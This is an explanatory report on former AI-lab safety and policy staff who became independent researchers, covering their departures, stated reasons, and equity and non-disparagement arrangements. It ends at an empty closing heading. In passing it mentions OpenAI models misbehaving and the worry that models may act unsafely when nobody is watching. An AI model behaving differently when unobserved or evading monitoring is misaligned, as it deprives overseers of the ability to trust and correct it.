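# Former AI lab safety and policy staff who became independent researchers

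## Who counts as an independent former lab researcher?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. Their safety staff test models for dangerous abilities, study how to make them behave as intended, or run the safeguards. Their policy staff research or advise on how companies and governments should govern AI. Many of these people have resigned since 2024. Some moved to a rival lab, and some joined or founded nonprofits. A smaller group became independent, writing papers, essays and policy advice without an employer. Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo, who all left OpenAI in late 2024, are among the best known.

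Outsiders are interested in this group because its members know from experience how a lab makes decisions and no longer need the lab's approval to publish. But their inside knowledge becomes outdated, and the terms of their departure can restrict what they say.

### What safety and policy teams do

Much of a safety team's daily work is finding and documenting what the next model can do that it should not. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Steven Adler* that Adler led evaluations (structured tests) at OpenAI for dangerous capabilities and for the ability of AI systems to do useful AI research. His last project there concerned "personhood credentials", ways for people to prove online that they are real without giving up their privacy. Brundage writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that his teams started the company's external red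 teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and drove the first several system cards, the reports on risks and testing that accompany a model. David Robinson later wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

Other safety staff work on longer-term problems. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved in May 2024, looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. People above these teams decide what to do with their findings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, that the company had consolidated all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.

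Policy staff ask what rules the company and the world should have. Brundage rose from research scientist to Head of Policy Research and then to Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In that last role, his job was to tell executives and the board how prepared the company was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rosie Campbell led a team called Policy Frontiers, whose task was to "anticipate neglected but important AI policy issues", as she put it on Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell*. A newer team, Strategic Futures, covers catastrophic risk, the effect of AI on jobs, and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), according to its first head in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*.

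Safety and policy staff overlap a lot, so it makes sense to treat them as one population. Campbell's policy work included dangerous-capability evaluations, Brundage's policy researchers produced system cards, and Robinson joined OpenAI as head of policy planning before he moved to safety.

### What a leaver gives up

Pay is the most obvious loss and the worst documented. PulseAugur's *OpenAI researchers depart amid AGI safety fears* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives $555,000 for an "AI Preparedness Officer" at OpenAI. This is a figure for one job from a weak source, and it is little evidence of what Adler or Campbell earned. Staff also hold company equity, which can be worth a great deal. Ngo wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, that a post there had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, to donate the money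 quickly.

The monetary value of colleagues is harder to estimate. Brundage had managed dozens of people at OpenAI. His farewell post ends with an appeal for possible cofounders, research assistants, a chief of staff and anyone who knows how to run a nonprofit, which gives some idea of how much support people at a large employer take for granted.

Lab staff who evaluate models before release also see them before the public does, and some models are never released. In October 2024, Brundage thought the gap between what labs had and what they sold was not large. That may well have been right at the time, but it is a poor guide to late 2026. The News International reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, and outside researchers cannot examine those problems.

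Computing power matters most to people who run experiments, and they may lose less of it by leaving than it seems. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power, but the team never got it, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete's *End of an Era* recounts. For policy staff, losing inside information probably matters more. Brundage gave the example of inference, the computing a model uses while it answers rather than while it trains. He wrote that people inside the labs had understood for some time that more inference could improve performance, while public analysis of the policy implications had only just begun in earnest. He accepted that he would lose access to some information of this kind and judged that enough was public to work with.

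A lab can give former staff some of these resources after they leave. OpenAI offered Brundage funding, API credits (free use of its models) and early access to new models, without requiring review of his publications. He left the offer open because accepting might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

### Where the boundary runs

An independent researcher is someone whose main work is their own research, writing or advice, with no employer that sets their topics or approves their publications. Not needing approval to publish most clearly separates them from lab staff, whose employers review what they may publish. Brundage, who had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication review policy, named such review among his reasons for leaving.

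Titles are a bad guide to who meets the definition. A newsletter writer with a fellowship is independent if the fellowship pays for or supports the writing and leaves the choice of subject to the writer. But a fellowship doesn't show that someone has left a lab. Campbell's profile at Roots of Progress, a nonprofit that runs a fellowship for writers, dates from when she was still leading a team at OpenAI. A non-resident fellowship at a think tank doesn't show it either, because it is usually an affiliation and not a job. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, said that he would keep his non-resident post at the Foundation for American Innovation when he joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026 to run Strategic Futures. He counts as lab staff, though someone with the same title and no lab job could easily be independent.

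Founders are harder to classify because they choose their own subject but take on a payroll, donors and a mission statement. In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit institute that argues for outside safety audits of the top labs (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He is probably best described as an independent researcher for the fifteen months between OpenAI and AVERI, and as the head of an independent organisation since then. Even the first label is slightly generous, since his farewell post already said that he meant to start a nonprofit or join one. A person who takes a job at someone else's nonprofit falls outside the definition, however independent of the labs the nonprofit is.

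A professor who returns to a university technically meets the definition, because universities seldom choose a professor's topics or vet the papers. But professors belong in a separate category because they have a salary, students and an institution behind them. The interesting question about people like Adler and Ngo is how anyone does this work without those. No one in the table below returned to a university post.

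Outside researchers hosted by a lab are the most awkward to classify. In April 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship that invites external researchers to do independent safety work at the lab, according to The Next Web. Whether these fellows are independent depends on who approves their topics and papers, which the announcement's use of the word "independent" doesn't establish.

The definition also excludes people who moved to another lab and people who worked outside safety and policy. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, left OpenAI in May 2024 and went on to co-lead a safety team at Anthropic. Millions of people viewed the warning about self-improving AI that Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but he was not safety or policy staff. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places him on the pretraining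 team, which does the first and largest stage of building a model.

### The documented cases

Seven people have left safety or policy work at a frontier lab and have a path since then that is at least partly on the public record. Brundage's last day was a Friday in October 2024. Ngo left about three weeks later, according to Data Center Dynamics, and Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that he planned "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The podcast Manifold still introduces him as an independent researcher, now with a book of short stories from December 2025. OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* noted that Adler also left in late 2024 but did not announce it until January 2025. Campbell left soon after Brundage and told colleagues that she could pursue the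 mission better from outside, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. She is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI consciousness and welfare, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*.

The three later cases are weaker. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, announced in February 2026 that he would take a poetry degree (Pring, 2026, *Anthropic AI safety researcher says “world is in peril”*). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a short digest of a Wired story. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) confirms that he left. Reports differ on David Robinson's title. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says he led the Safety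 Systems team, a job that other outlets attribute to Johannes Heidecke, so the table uses Robinson's own description of his work.

| Person | Former role | Left | First status afterwards | Status in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Independent policy researcher, planning a nonprofit | Founder of AVERI, a nonprofit | Brundage; Kahn |
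| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher, OpenAI; earlier, safety researcher at Google DeepMind | November 2024 | "Mostly-independent" researcher | Independent researcher and author | Transformer; Manifold |
| Steven Adler | Lead on dangerous-capability evaluations and other safety work, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Independent researcher | Independent researcher, on an undated profile | MATS; OODA Loop |
| Rosie Campbell | Head of Policy Frontiers, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Left to work on AI safety externally | Managing director, Eleos AI Research | PC Gamer; MATS |
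| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | Planned a poetry degree | Not documented | Pring |
| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, formerly head of Mission Alignment, OpenAI | July 2026 | Planned safety work outside a major lab | Not documented | AInauten; Axios |
| David Robinson | Lead writer of launch safety reports, OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Essay in The Atlantic, 3 October | Too recent to say | Mint; The News International |

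On a strict reading, only Ngo and Adler are independent researchers in late 2026, and the source for Adler is an undated page. Brundage was also one until January. Achiam and Robinson may turn out to qualify.

This report leaves out several well-known former staff because the public record doesn't show what they did for a living after leaving their labs. William Saunders left OpenAI and, in August 2024, co-signed a letter about a California AI bill. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 and explained why in a New York Times essay.

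### Limits of the sample

No lab or outside body appears to have published a census of departures, and the table leans heavily towards people who like to write in public. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026 without an announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Reporters noticed because of her title, but they would probably have missed a junior evaluator's departure. Even Adler's exit went largely unnoticed until he posted about it. Dismissals are another gap. Bot Mutiny, a small site that relays press reports, cites the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) on three safety researchers whom OpenAI let go over alleged mishandling of sensitive information.

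Six of the seven people in the table left OpenAI, and the seventh left Anthropic. Google DeepMind appears only as an earlier employer of Ngo. Seven cases are too few to tell whether OpenAI dominates the table because it loses more of these staff, because its former staff talk more, or because journalists watch it more closely.

The most quoted figure for departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That makes roughly 14 departures, or 47 percent. This is one former employee's count, made after he left, and he published no list. OpenAI's statement in Fortune defended the company's safety record but gave no figure.

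It is unclear who belongs in the 30. Fortune named ten people who had left besides Kokotajlo, including the cofounder John Schulman, whom Transformer that November listed among those "not primarily focused on AI safety". Transformer also named six safety-focused people whom Fortune had not. That makes seventeen including Kokotajlo, but not counting Brundage and Ngo, who left after the estimate. Kokotajlo may have used a narrower definition or counted over a shorter period. He also said that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar work, and his count excluded people who work on the safety of current products. Obsolete later overstated the figure, writing in October 2024 that Fortune had reported "more than half".

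Nobody seems to have redone the count since. Nolan (2025) repeated Kokotajlo's "nearly half" in January 2025 without a new count. Later reporting describes a series of senior exits and reorganisations. Gizmodo lists the leaders who left, from Leike in May 2024 to Heidecke in July 2026, and Axios adds Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Closing a team doesn't always mean its members leave the company. When OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, all seven members moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI has also hired heavily since Kokotajlo's count, so subtracting the new leavers from his 16 would give a meaningless number.

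## What reasons did they give for leaving company employment?

Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Robinson publicly explained why they left OpenAI. Their reasons were mostly of four kinds: OpenAI limited what they could publish, working for a company made them biased or made them look biased, the company no longer had a place for their work, or they had lost trust in how its leaders ran it. Only Brundage emphasized the first two. Campbell left after OpenAI dissolved the team around her. Ngo wrote of lost trust in November 2024, and Robinson made the same complaint much more harshly in October 2026. Adler also announced his departure publicly, but he wrote mainly about the race between labs, which no single employer controls, and doesn't seem to have said whether it was why he left.

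### Limits on publishing

Brundage announced his resignation two days before he left. He had been at OpenAI for over six years and described advising its executives and board as essentially his dream job, but he had concluded that he could influence AI more from outside the industry. He gave three reasons for this and declined to rank them because they were related.

His first reason was opportunity cost. He had no time for several research topics that he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more impact if it came from outside a company. Publication review made this worse, because OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits, but for him "the constraints have become too much".

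His complaint seems to have been about breadth and speed. He said he had already published on all six of his planned research topics, some of it while at OpenAI, and that the difference outside would be his angle and how quickly he could share his findings. He didn't name a paper that OpenAI had blocked. The closest example in the post is a paper on "levels of AI", a framework his team had been developing. He hoped he and OpenAI could publish it soon, which might mean that it was waiting for approval or only that it was unfinished.

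Press accounts made the dispute sound sharper than Brundage had. Business Insider wrote that he had referred to disagreements with OpenAI over which research he could publish, but he had written only that he wouldn't say he had always agreed with the company's stance. Fortune (2024) compared his case with that of Helen Toner, a member of the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023. Altman had earlier rebuked Toner for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. That episode suggests that Altman cared what people connected with OpenAI published, but it is weak evidence about publication review because Toner was a director and Altman's complaint did not concern the procedure for employees' papers.

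Publication review also seems to have bothered Brundage more than it did his colleagues. Campbell's research was more unusual than his, and she told colleagues she was glad the company had supported it.

### Bias and the appearance of bias

Brundage worried about being biased and about appearing biased to outsiders. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure that some bias had got into his analysis despite his efforts. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with a financial interest in them, and he knew that his employer affected how they took what he said.

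The second worry mattered so much to Brundage because he had changed his mind about how policy gets made. Some years earlier he had told effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, that forecasting when AI would gain particular abilities wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many policies make sense whatever the date. By 2024 he had come to think that most policymakers would not act unless they saw the situation as urgent. Somebody therefore had to convince them that AI was improving very quickly, but people often dismissed that claim as hype when it came from a company selling AI. If he was right, his job at OpenAI made the message he most wanted to deliver less believable.

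Resigning could only partly solve the problem. He expected some critics to call him too sympathetic to industry because he had worked in it for years. He expected others to dismiss him because he knew many effective altruists, although he had often criticised the movement and did not consider himself a member.

Brundage still thought that people should work at OpenAI "in many/most cases". Company staff make many decisions about frontier AI that regulation doesn't settle, so he thought the care each employee took could affect those decisions. He particularly recommended work on safety and security, but also thought that people building products or more capable models could use their influence to push the company in a safer direction. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* adds that he urged the colleagues he was leaving to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company.

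Brundage thought that some kinds of policy research were better done outside, and that this was less often true of safety and security work. He didn't explain why, but his other arguments suggest a reason. Other researchers can test whether a safety technique works, whoever invented it. A proposal for regulating AI is harder to test, so readers rely more on their opinion of its author, and they have good reason to be suspicious if the author works for a company that the rules would bind. Still, he wanted some people inside OpenAI to push for good policy positions, and he saw value in independent safety research.

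On this advice, Brundage himself had a better reason to leave than Adler did, since much of Adler's work was safety testing.

### Work that no longer had a place

Brundage's third reason was that he had done much of what he set out to do. As Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he had come to distinguish OpenAI's readiness to handle more powerful AI from the world's readiness to manage it. He had already told its executives and board a fair amount about the gaps he saw at the company. The world's readiness depended partly on governments regulating OpenAI and its competitors, and he thought he could do more about this from outside.

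The best-known line in the post is that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. Brundage wrote that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, though quoted alone it reads like a reason for resigning in disgust. He also distinguished being ready in 2024 from being on track to be ready in time. He gave no verdict on the second, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

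OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team as Brundage left. CNBC, in a report carried by NBC DFW, noted that the company had also disbanded its Superalignment team just one year after announcing it. Brundage described the end of his own team in milder terms. He said its economists would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, the remaining staff would join other teams, and some projects would go to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building.

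It is unclear whether OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team because Brundage was leaving or whether he left partly because the team was breaking up. He did not give the closure as a reason, but he wrote that the economists had been part of the team "until recently", so it had probably begun to shrink before his announcement.

In her farewell message on Slack, OpenAI's internal chat system, Campbell linked her decision to leave with Brundage's departure and the dissolution of the team. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the API, the service through which developers use OpenAI's models, and had later moved to policy research under Brundage. Her topics there included dangerous capabilities, rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and digital sentience (whether an AI system could have experiences). She called this a "neglected, slightly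 weird kind of policy research" and said it broke her heart a little that she could see no place to continue it at OpenAI.

Campbell's case shows how much unusual research inside a company can depend on one manager. OpenAI still had its Safety Advisory Group, but that committee dealt with the risks of the company's models and had no obvious reason to study digital sentience. After Brundage and his team were gone, nobody else at OpenAI seems to have had a reason to protect work like hers.

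Some of the changes over the previous year had also unsettled her, as had the loss of people who shaped the company's culture. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was "not simply to 'build AGI'" and asked them to seriously consider that their current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

### Loss of trust in the leadership

Ngo resigned soon after Brundage, who had been his boss. In a message to colleagues that Transformer quoted, Ngo wrote that he had many "unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term.

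Ngo didn't say which events he meant. The board had fired Altman almost exactly a year earlier, saying that he had not been "consistently candid", and had reinstated him within days. Since then, OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, and Jan Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety. Ngo described open questions and accused nobody, though it is natural to infer that he no longer trusted the leadership. He was much more guarded than Leike, who wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point", or Kokotajlo, who said outright that he had gradually lost trust in them.

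Ngo also gave a reason that had less to do with OpenAI. According to Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He thought OpenAI was on track with the "making AGI" half of its mission, but that he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to making AGI go well, especially to preventing existential risks. He added that the scale of what AGI might do can amplify people's biases, rationalisations and tribalism.

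Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, titled his essay in The Atlantic "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". The Indian Express reports that he objected to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought AI had become too powerful for trial and error and needed safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

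Robinson traced the method to the character of the people running the company. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him describing a culture that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" and saying that humility does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. By then there had been a serious security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had reported several incidents of its own models misbehaving. Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone built significantly more capable systems.

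He blamed the whole industry, not only OpenAI, for taking too little care. He had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so he was also criticising arrangements he had helped create. This makes him harder to dismiss as an outsider who doesn't understand how the company manages risk, though he could still be wrong about its culture.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could "safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. This answers the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it doesn't really answer Robinson's main objection. A company that pauses whenever it finds a problem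 can still be relying on finding each problem before it does serious harm. Better monitoring would find problems sooner, but Robinson wanted evidence of safety before the company built the next system.

### The race between labs

When Adler announced his departure on X, he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble, with huge downside." He said that no lab had a solution to alignment, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. Nolan also quotes him saying he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and unsure whether humanity would survive long enough for him to need his retirement savings.

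Adler argued that good intentions at one lab are not enough. If a lab delays a release to solve a safety problem, a rival that skips the problem can catch up or take the lead, so the careful lab loses ground without making the world much safer. Every lab can foresee this, so each has a reason to hurry, even those that would prefer to go slowly. Adler called this "a really bad equilibrium" and hoped that the labs would be candid about what safety regulation they needed.

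Brundage had described much the same mechanism three months earlier, and Adler was among those who commented on drafts of his post. Brundage added that a lab can't easily check what its competitors are doing, so it may cut corners because it assumes they already are. He also said he was not talking about OpenAI in particular. Anyone who accepts this account would expect moving to a rival lab to solve very little, which may be part of why Adler's statement focused much less on his employer than Robinson's did.

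In the posts that Nolan quotes, Adler announced that he had left and described what frightened him, but he did not say that he resigned because of the race; readers inferred the connection. He also wrote that he would miss many parts of his time at OpenAI, and he did not immediately respond when Fortune asked him for details.

### Reading the statements as evidence

All of these people had more than one audience. Ngo and Campbell wrote messages to colleagues and then made them public. Brundage wrote for the public, but he thanked Altman, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, Adler and Robinson for their input on drafts. That doesn't mean they approved the text, and Brundage said the views were his own. But he was still an employee handing over projects when he published, and the company had offered to support his next venture, so he had good reasons to be tactful whatever he thought.

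Adler and Robinson published after they had resigned, and theirs were the most alarmed of the five statements. This is too small a sample to establish that people speak more freely once they leave, and Robinson was also reacting to two more years of events.

The departures of late 2024 were also connected. Ngo left within weeks of his boss's departure, and Campbell named Brundage's exit as one of her reasons. Their explanations are probably better read as three accounts of one group breaking up than as three separate judgments of OpenAI.

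Some reasons may never have become public. In the early 2025 thread *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, one participant said they had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought them insufficiently cautious. According to the participant, most of them left mainly because they found the work "very unpleasant" and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and most did not directly criticise their companies afterwards.

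None of the four who left OpenAI in 2024 described the job that way. Ngo said he had really enjoyed it, and Campbell called it a special place. They may have been happier than the people this participant knew, or kept the unpleasant parts to themselves. The participant named no companies or individuals, so nobody can check which is true.

Participants in the same thread disagreed about whether people like Brundage and Ngo had resigned in protest. One thought only one or two safety staff had ever quit a leading lab to protest poor safety policies. Another counted around six who had accused OpenAI of recklessness when they announced their exits, and argued that they had at least used their leaving as a protest, whatever had caused it. The first replied that neither Brundage nor Ngo had given safety policies as a reason.

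The first participant is right about the wording. Brundage's reasons were about his own work and credibility, and Ngo mentioned no particular policy. But a colleague could hardly read Ngo's doubts about whether his work would benefit the world as a neutral career move, and one participant pointed out that Brundage wrote many harsher things about OpenAI after he left. Brundage's farewell post is good evidence of what he was willing to say in October 2024, but somewhat weaker evidence of everything he thought.

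Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic is vaguer still. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He could have meant Anthropic's values, his own or everyone's. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* put him among the staff raising alarms about safety, ethics and speed, but reported that he had not specified why he was leaving.

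## What can they keep, and what may they say, after leaving?

Contracts may account for some of the restraint in these farewell statements. Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing equity they had already earned. The threat worked so well partly because a lab's shares are slow to turn into money. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler all left after OpenAI had withdrawn it, but they still had to keep the company's secrets, and people who have spent years at a lab often still own shares in it.

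### From grant to cash

Equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay, according to Business Insider, and people accept a lower starting salary for the chance that their shares become very valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic are still private companies, so their staff can't sell shares on a stock exchange.

Labs often grant employees restricted stock units (RSUs), each a promise to deliver one share later. Employees earn the units, or "vest" them, by staying. A common schedule runs for four years, with nothing in the first year and a steady monthly or quarterly amount after that. Some labs have a shorter first wait. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's is six months.

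Employees who leave keep their vested units and lose the rest. Those with stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually have to buy within a set period after leaving, often 90 days. They may then owe tax on a gain they can't yet turn into cash.

Vested equity in a private company is only wealth on paper. The main way to sell it is a tender offer, an organised sale in which outside investors buy shares from existing shareholders. Management decides whether to hold one, sets the price, chooses who may take part and limits how much each person may sell, according to *How Pre-IPO Liquidity Is Changing Employee Compensation* by the valuation firm Eqvista. These sales have become common. PitchBook estimates that tender offers at US startups totalled about $18.4 billion in 2025, a figure cited in *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* by Augment, a marketplace for private shares.

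US law treats the value of an RSU as wages when the company delivers the share, so a well-paid Californian can owe close to half of it in federal and state income tax. Many private companies therefore deliver shares only when staff can sell them, such as through a tender offer or after a stock market listing. Otherwise staff would owe tax on shares they couldn't sell.

An initial public offering (IPO) lets anyone buy the shares. But employees and other early holders normally have to accept a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a period after the IPO, commonly 180 days. They carry the risk that the price falls during that time. Once the lock-up ends, former staff can sell without asking the company for anything.

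### An illustration with invented numbers

In this hypothetical example, a safety researcher joins a lab and receives 20,000 RSUs that vest evenly over four years. Two years later she receives another 8,000 on the same schedule. She resigns exactly four years after joining, when each unit is worth $200. All of her first grant has vested, but only half of her second has. She pays 45 percent tax whenever the company delivers shares.

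| Event | Units | Price | Value before tax | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She resigns and loses her unvested units | 4,000 | $200 | $800,000 | Nothing from these units |
| She keeps her vested units | 24,000 | $200 | $4.8 million | Wealth on paper, no cash |
| She sells in a tender offer that limits former staff to $2 million each | 10,000 | $200 | $2 million | $1.1 million in cash |
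| The company lists and keeps back 45 percent of her remaining units for tax | 14,000 | $300 | $4.2 million | 7,700 shares that she can't yet sell |
| The lock-up ends and she sells everything | 7,700 | $180 | $1.39 million | $1.39 million in cash |

She ends up with about $2.5 million in cash, roughly half of what her vested units seemed to be worth on the day she left. If she lives on $150,000 a year, the tender offer alone pays for about seven years of independent work. But if the company holds no tender offer, or bars former staff from it, she gets no cash from her equity until the lock-up ends.

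### OpenAI's exit agreements

Since at least 2019, OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, a practice Vox revealed in mid-May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a passage in which Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that the terms applied for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it.

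People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), they had to decide fairly quickly whether to give up what could be millions of dollars or promise to stay silent. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

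The company could also threaten to stop former staff from selling their units. This worked almost as well as cancelling the units, because tender offers were practically the only way to sell them for cash. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the equity, but might wait years for a public listing that might never happen.

Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He told the New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Elsewhere he estimated that it was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, which would put the family's total at around $2 million. Both figures come from Kokotajlo, who said the equity was hard to value. The $1.7 million also seems to be before tax, so he was probably risking closer to $1 million in cash.

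The New York Times reported only that he was willing to give up his equity, though some accounts say that he did. On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). If the company kept that promise, he kept his units, but he had no such promise when he refused to sign and so risked losing them.

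Altman's account of how this happened is only partly convincing. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published a document from April 10, 2023 that bore his signature. It was part of the incorporation papers for the entity that held staff equity, and it gave the company wide powers over that equity. He could have signed it without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied, but he had the terms in front of him a year before he apologised for them. OpenAI may never have taken back any vested equity, but the threat alone could silence people.

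OpenAI told CNBC that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Quartz. A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the former employee, so it is more likely to be part of a negotiated settlement. The exception probably explains why Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of former staff, not all.

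Outsiders had trouble checking who was free to speak, because someone still bound by a clause that forbids mentioning it couldn't easily say so. Piper later said she was quite confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreements. Less than two weeks after the release, five former OpenAI employees also signed a critical open letter under their own names. Several current employees signed it anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation.

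### How former staff sell their shares

OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested equity would have been worth much less to former staff if they still couldn't sell it. Earlier tender offers had made it harder for former staff to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. In June 2024, OpenAI told employees that current and former staff would take part in future tender offers on equal terms.

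Former staff didn't get quite equal treatment in the next sale. *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) describes the terms, citing a source with knowledge of the deal. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares at $210 each, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. About 400 current and former staff who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell up to $10 million each. If they offered more than SoftBank wanted, current staff had priority, and OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million each in sales.

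People could offer up to $2 billion of shares, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If everyone had offered the maximum, the entire $400 million would have been cut from former staff's sales. Even so, the new rules were much better than the old ones for most leavers. A former researcher who sold $2 million of shares could afford several years of unpaid work, even after tax. The change also applied to the people OpenAI had the strongest commercial reason to exclude. Goldman pointed out that the Anthropic founders who had come from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, seemed to meet the criteria.

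The next sale was much larger. In August 2025, Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, reported that current and former employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The sale in October came to $6.6 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. More than 600 people sold an average of close to $11 million each. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, which made up about a third of the total, and the rest averaged about $8 million. None of these figures separates current from former staff, so they don't show whether both groups had the same limit.

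OpenAI's valuation had roughly tripled in the ten months since the SoftBank sale. Units worth $1.7 million in early 2024 would probably have been worth several times more by October 2025, so that figure seems to understate what Kokotajlo was risking.

Share sales at Anthropic are harder to document. Augment reports that Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and that staff offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. Augment is a weak source because it has a commercial interest in this market, but the staff's reluctance to sell is easy to believe. Weeks later, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

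In June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a stock listing. The plan depended on regulators' review and market conditions, according to the company's statement quoted in Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). According to Bloomberg, trading could start as early as the autumn, and the reported date is now November 2026. The lock-up terms had not been announced as of September, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a vendor's page. If Anthropic lists in mid-November with the customary 180-day lock-up, its former staff could start selling in mid-May 2027.

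### Leaving early

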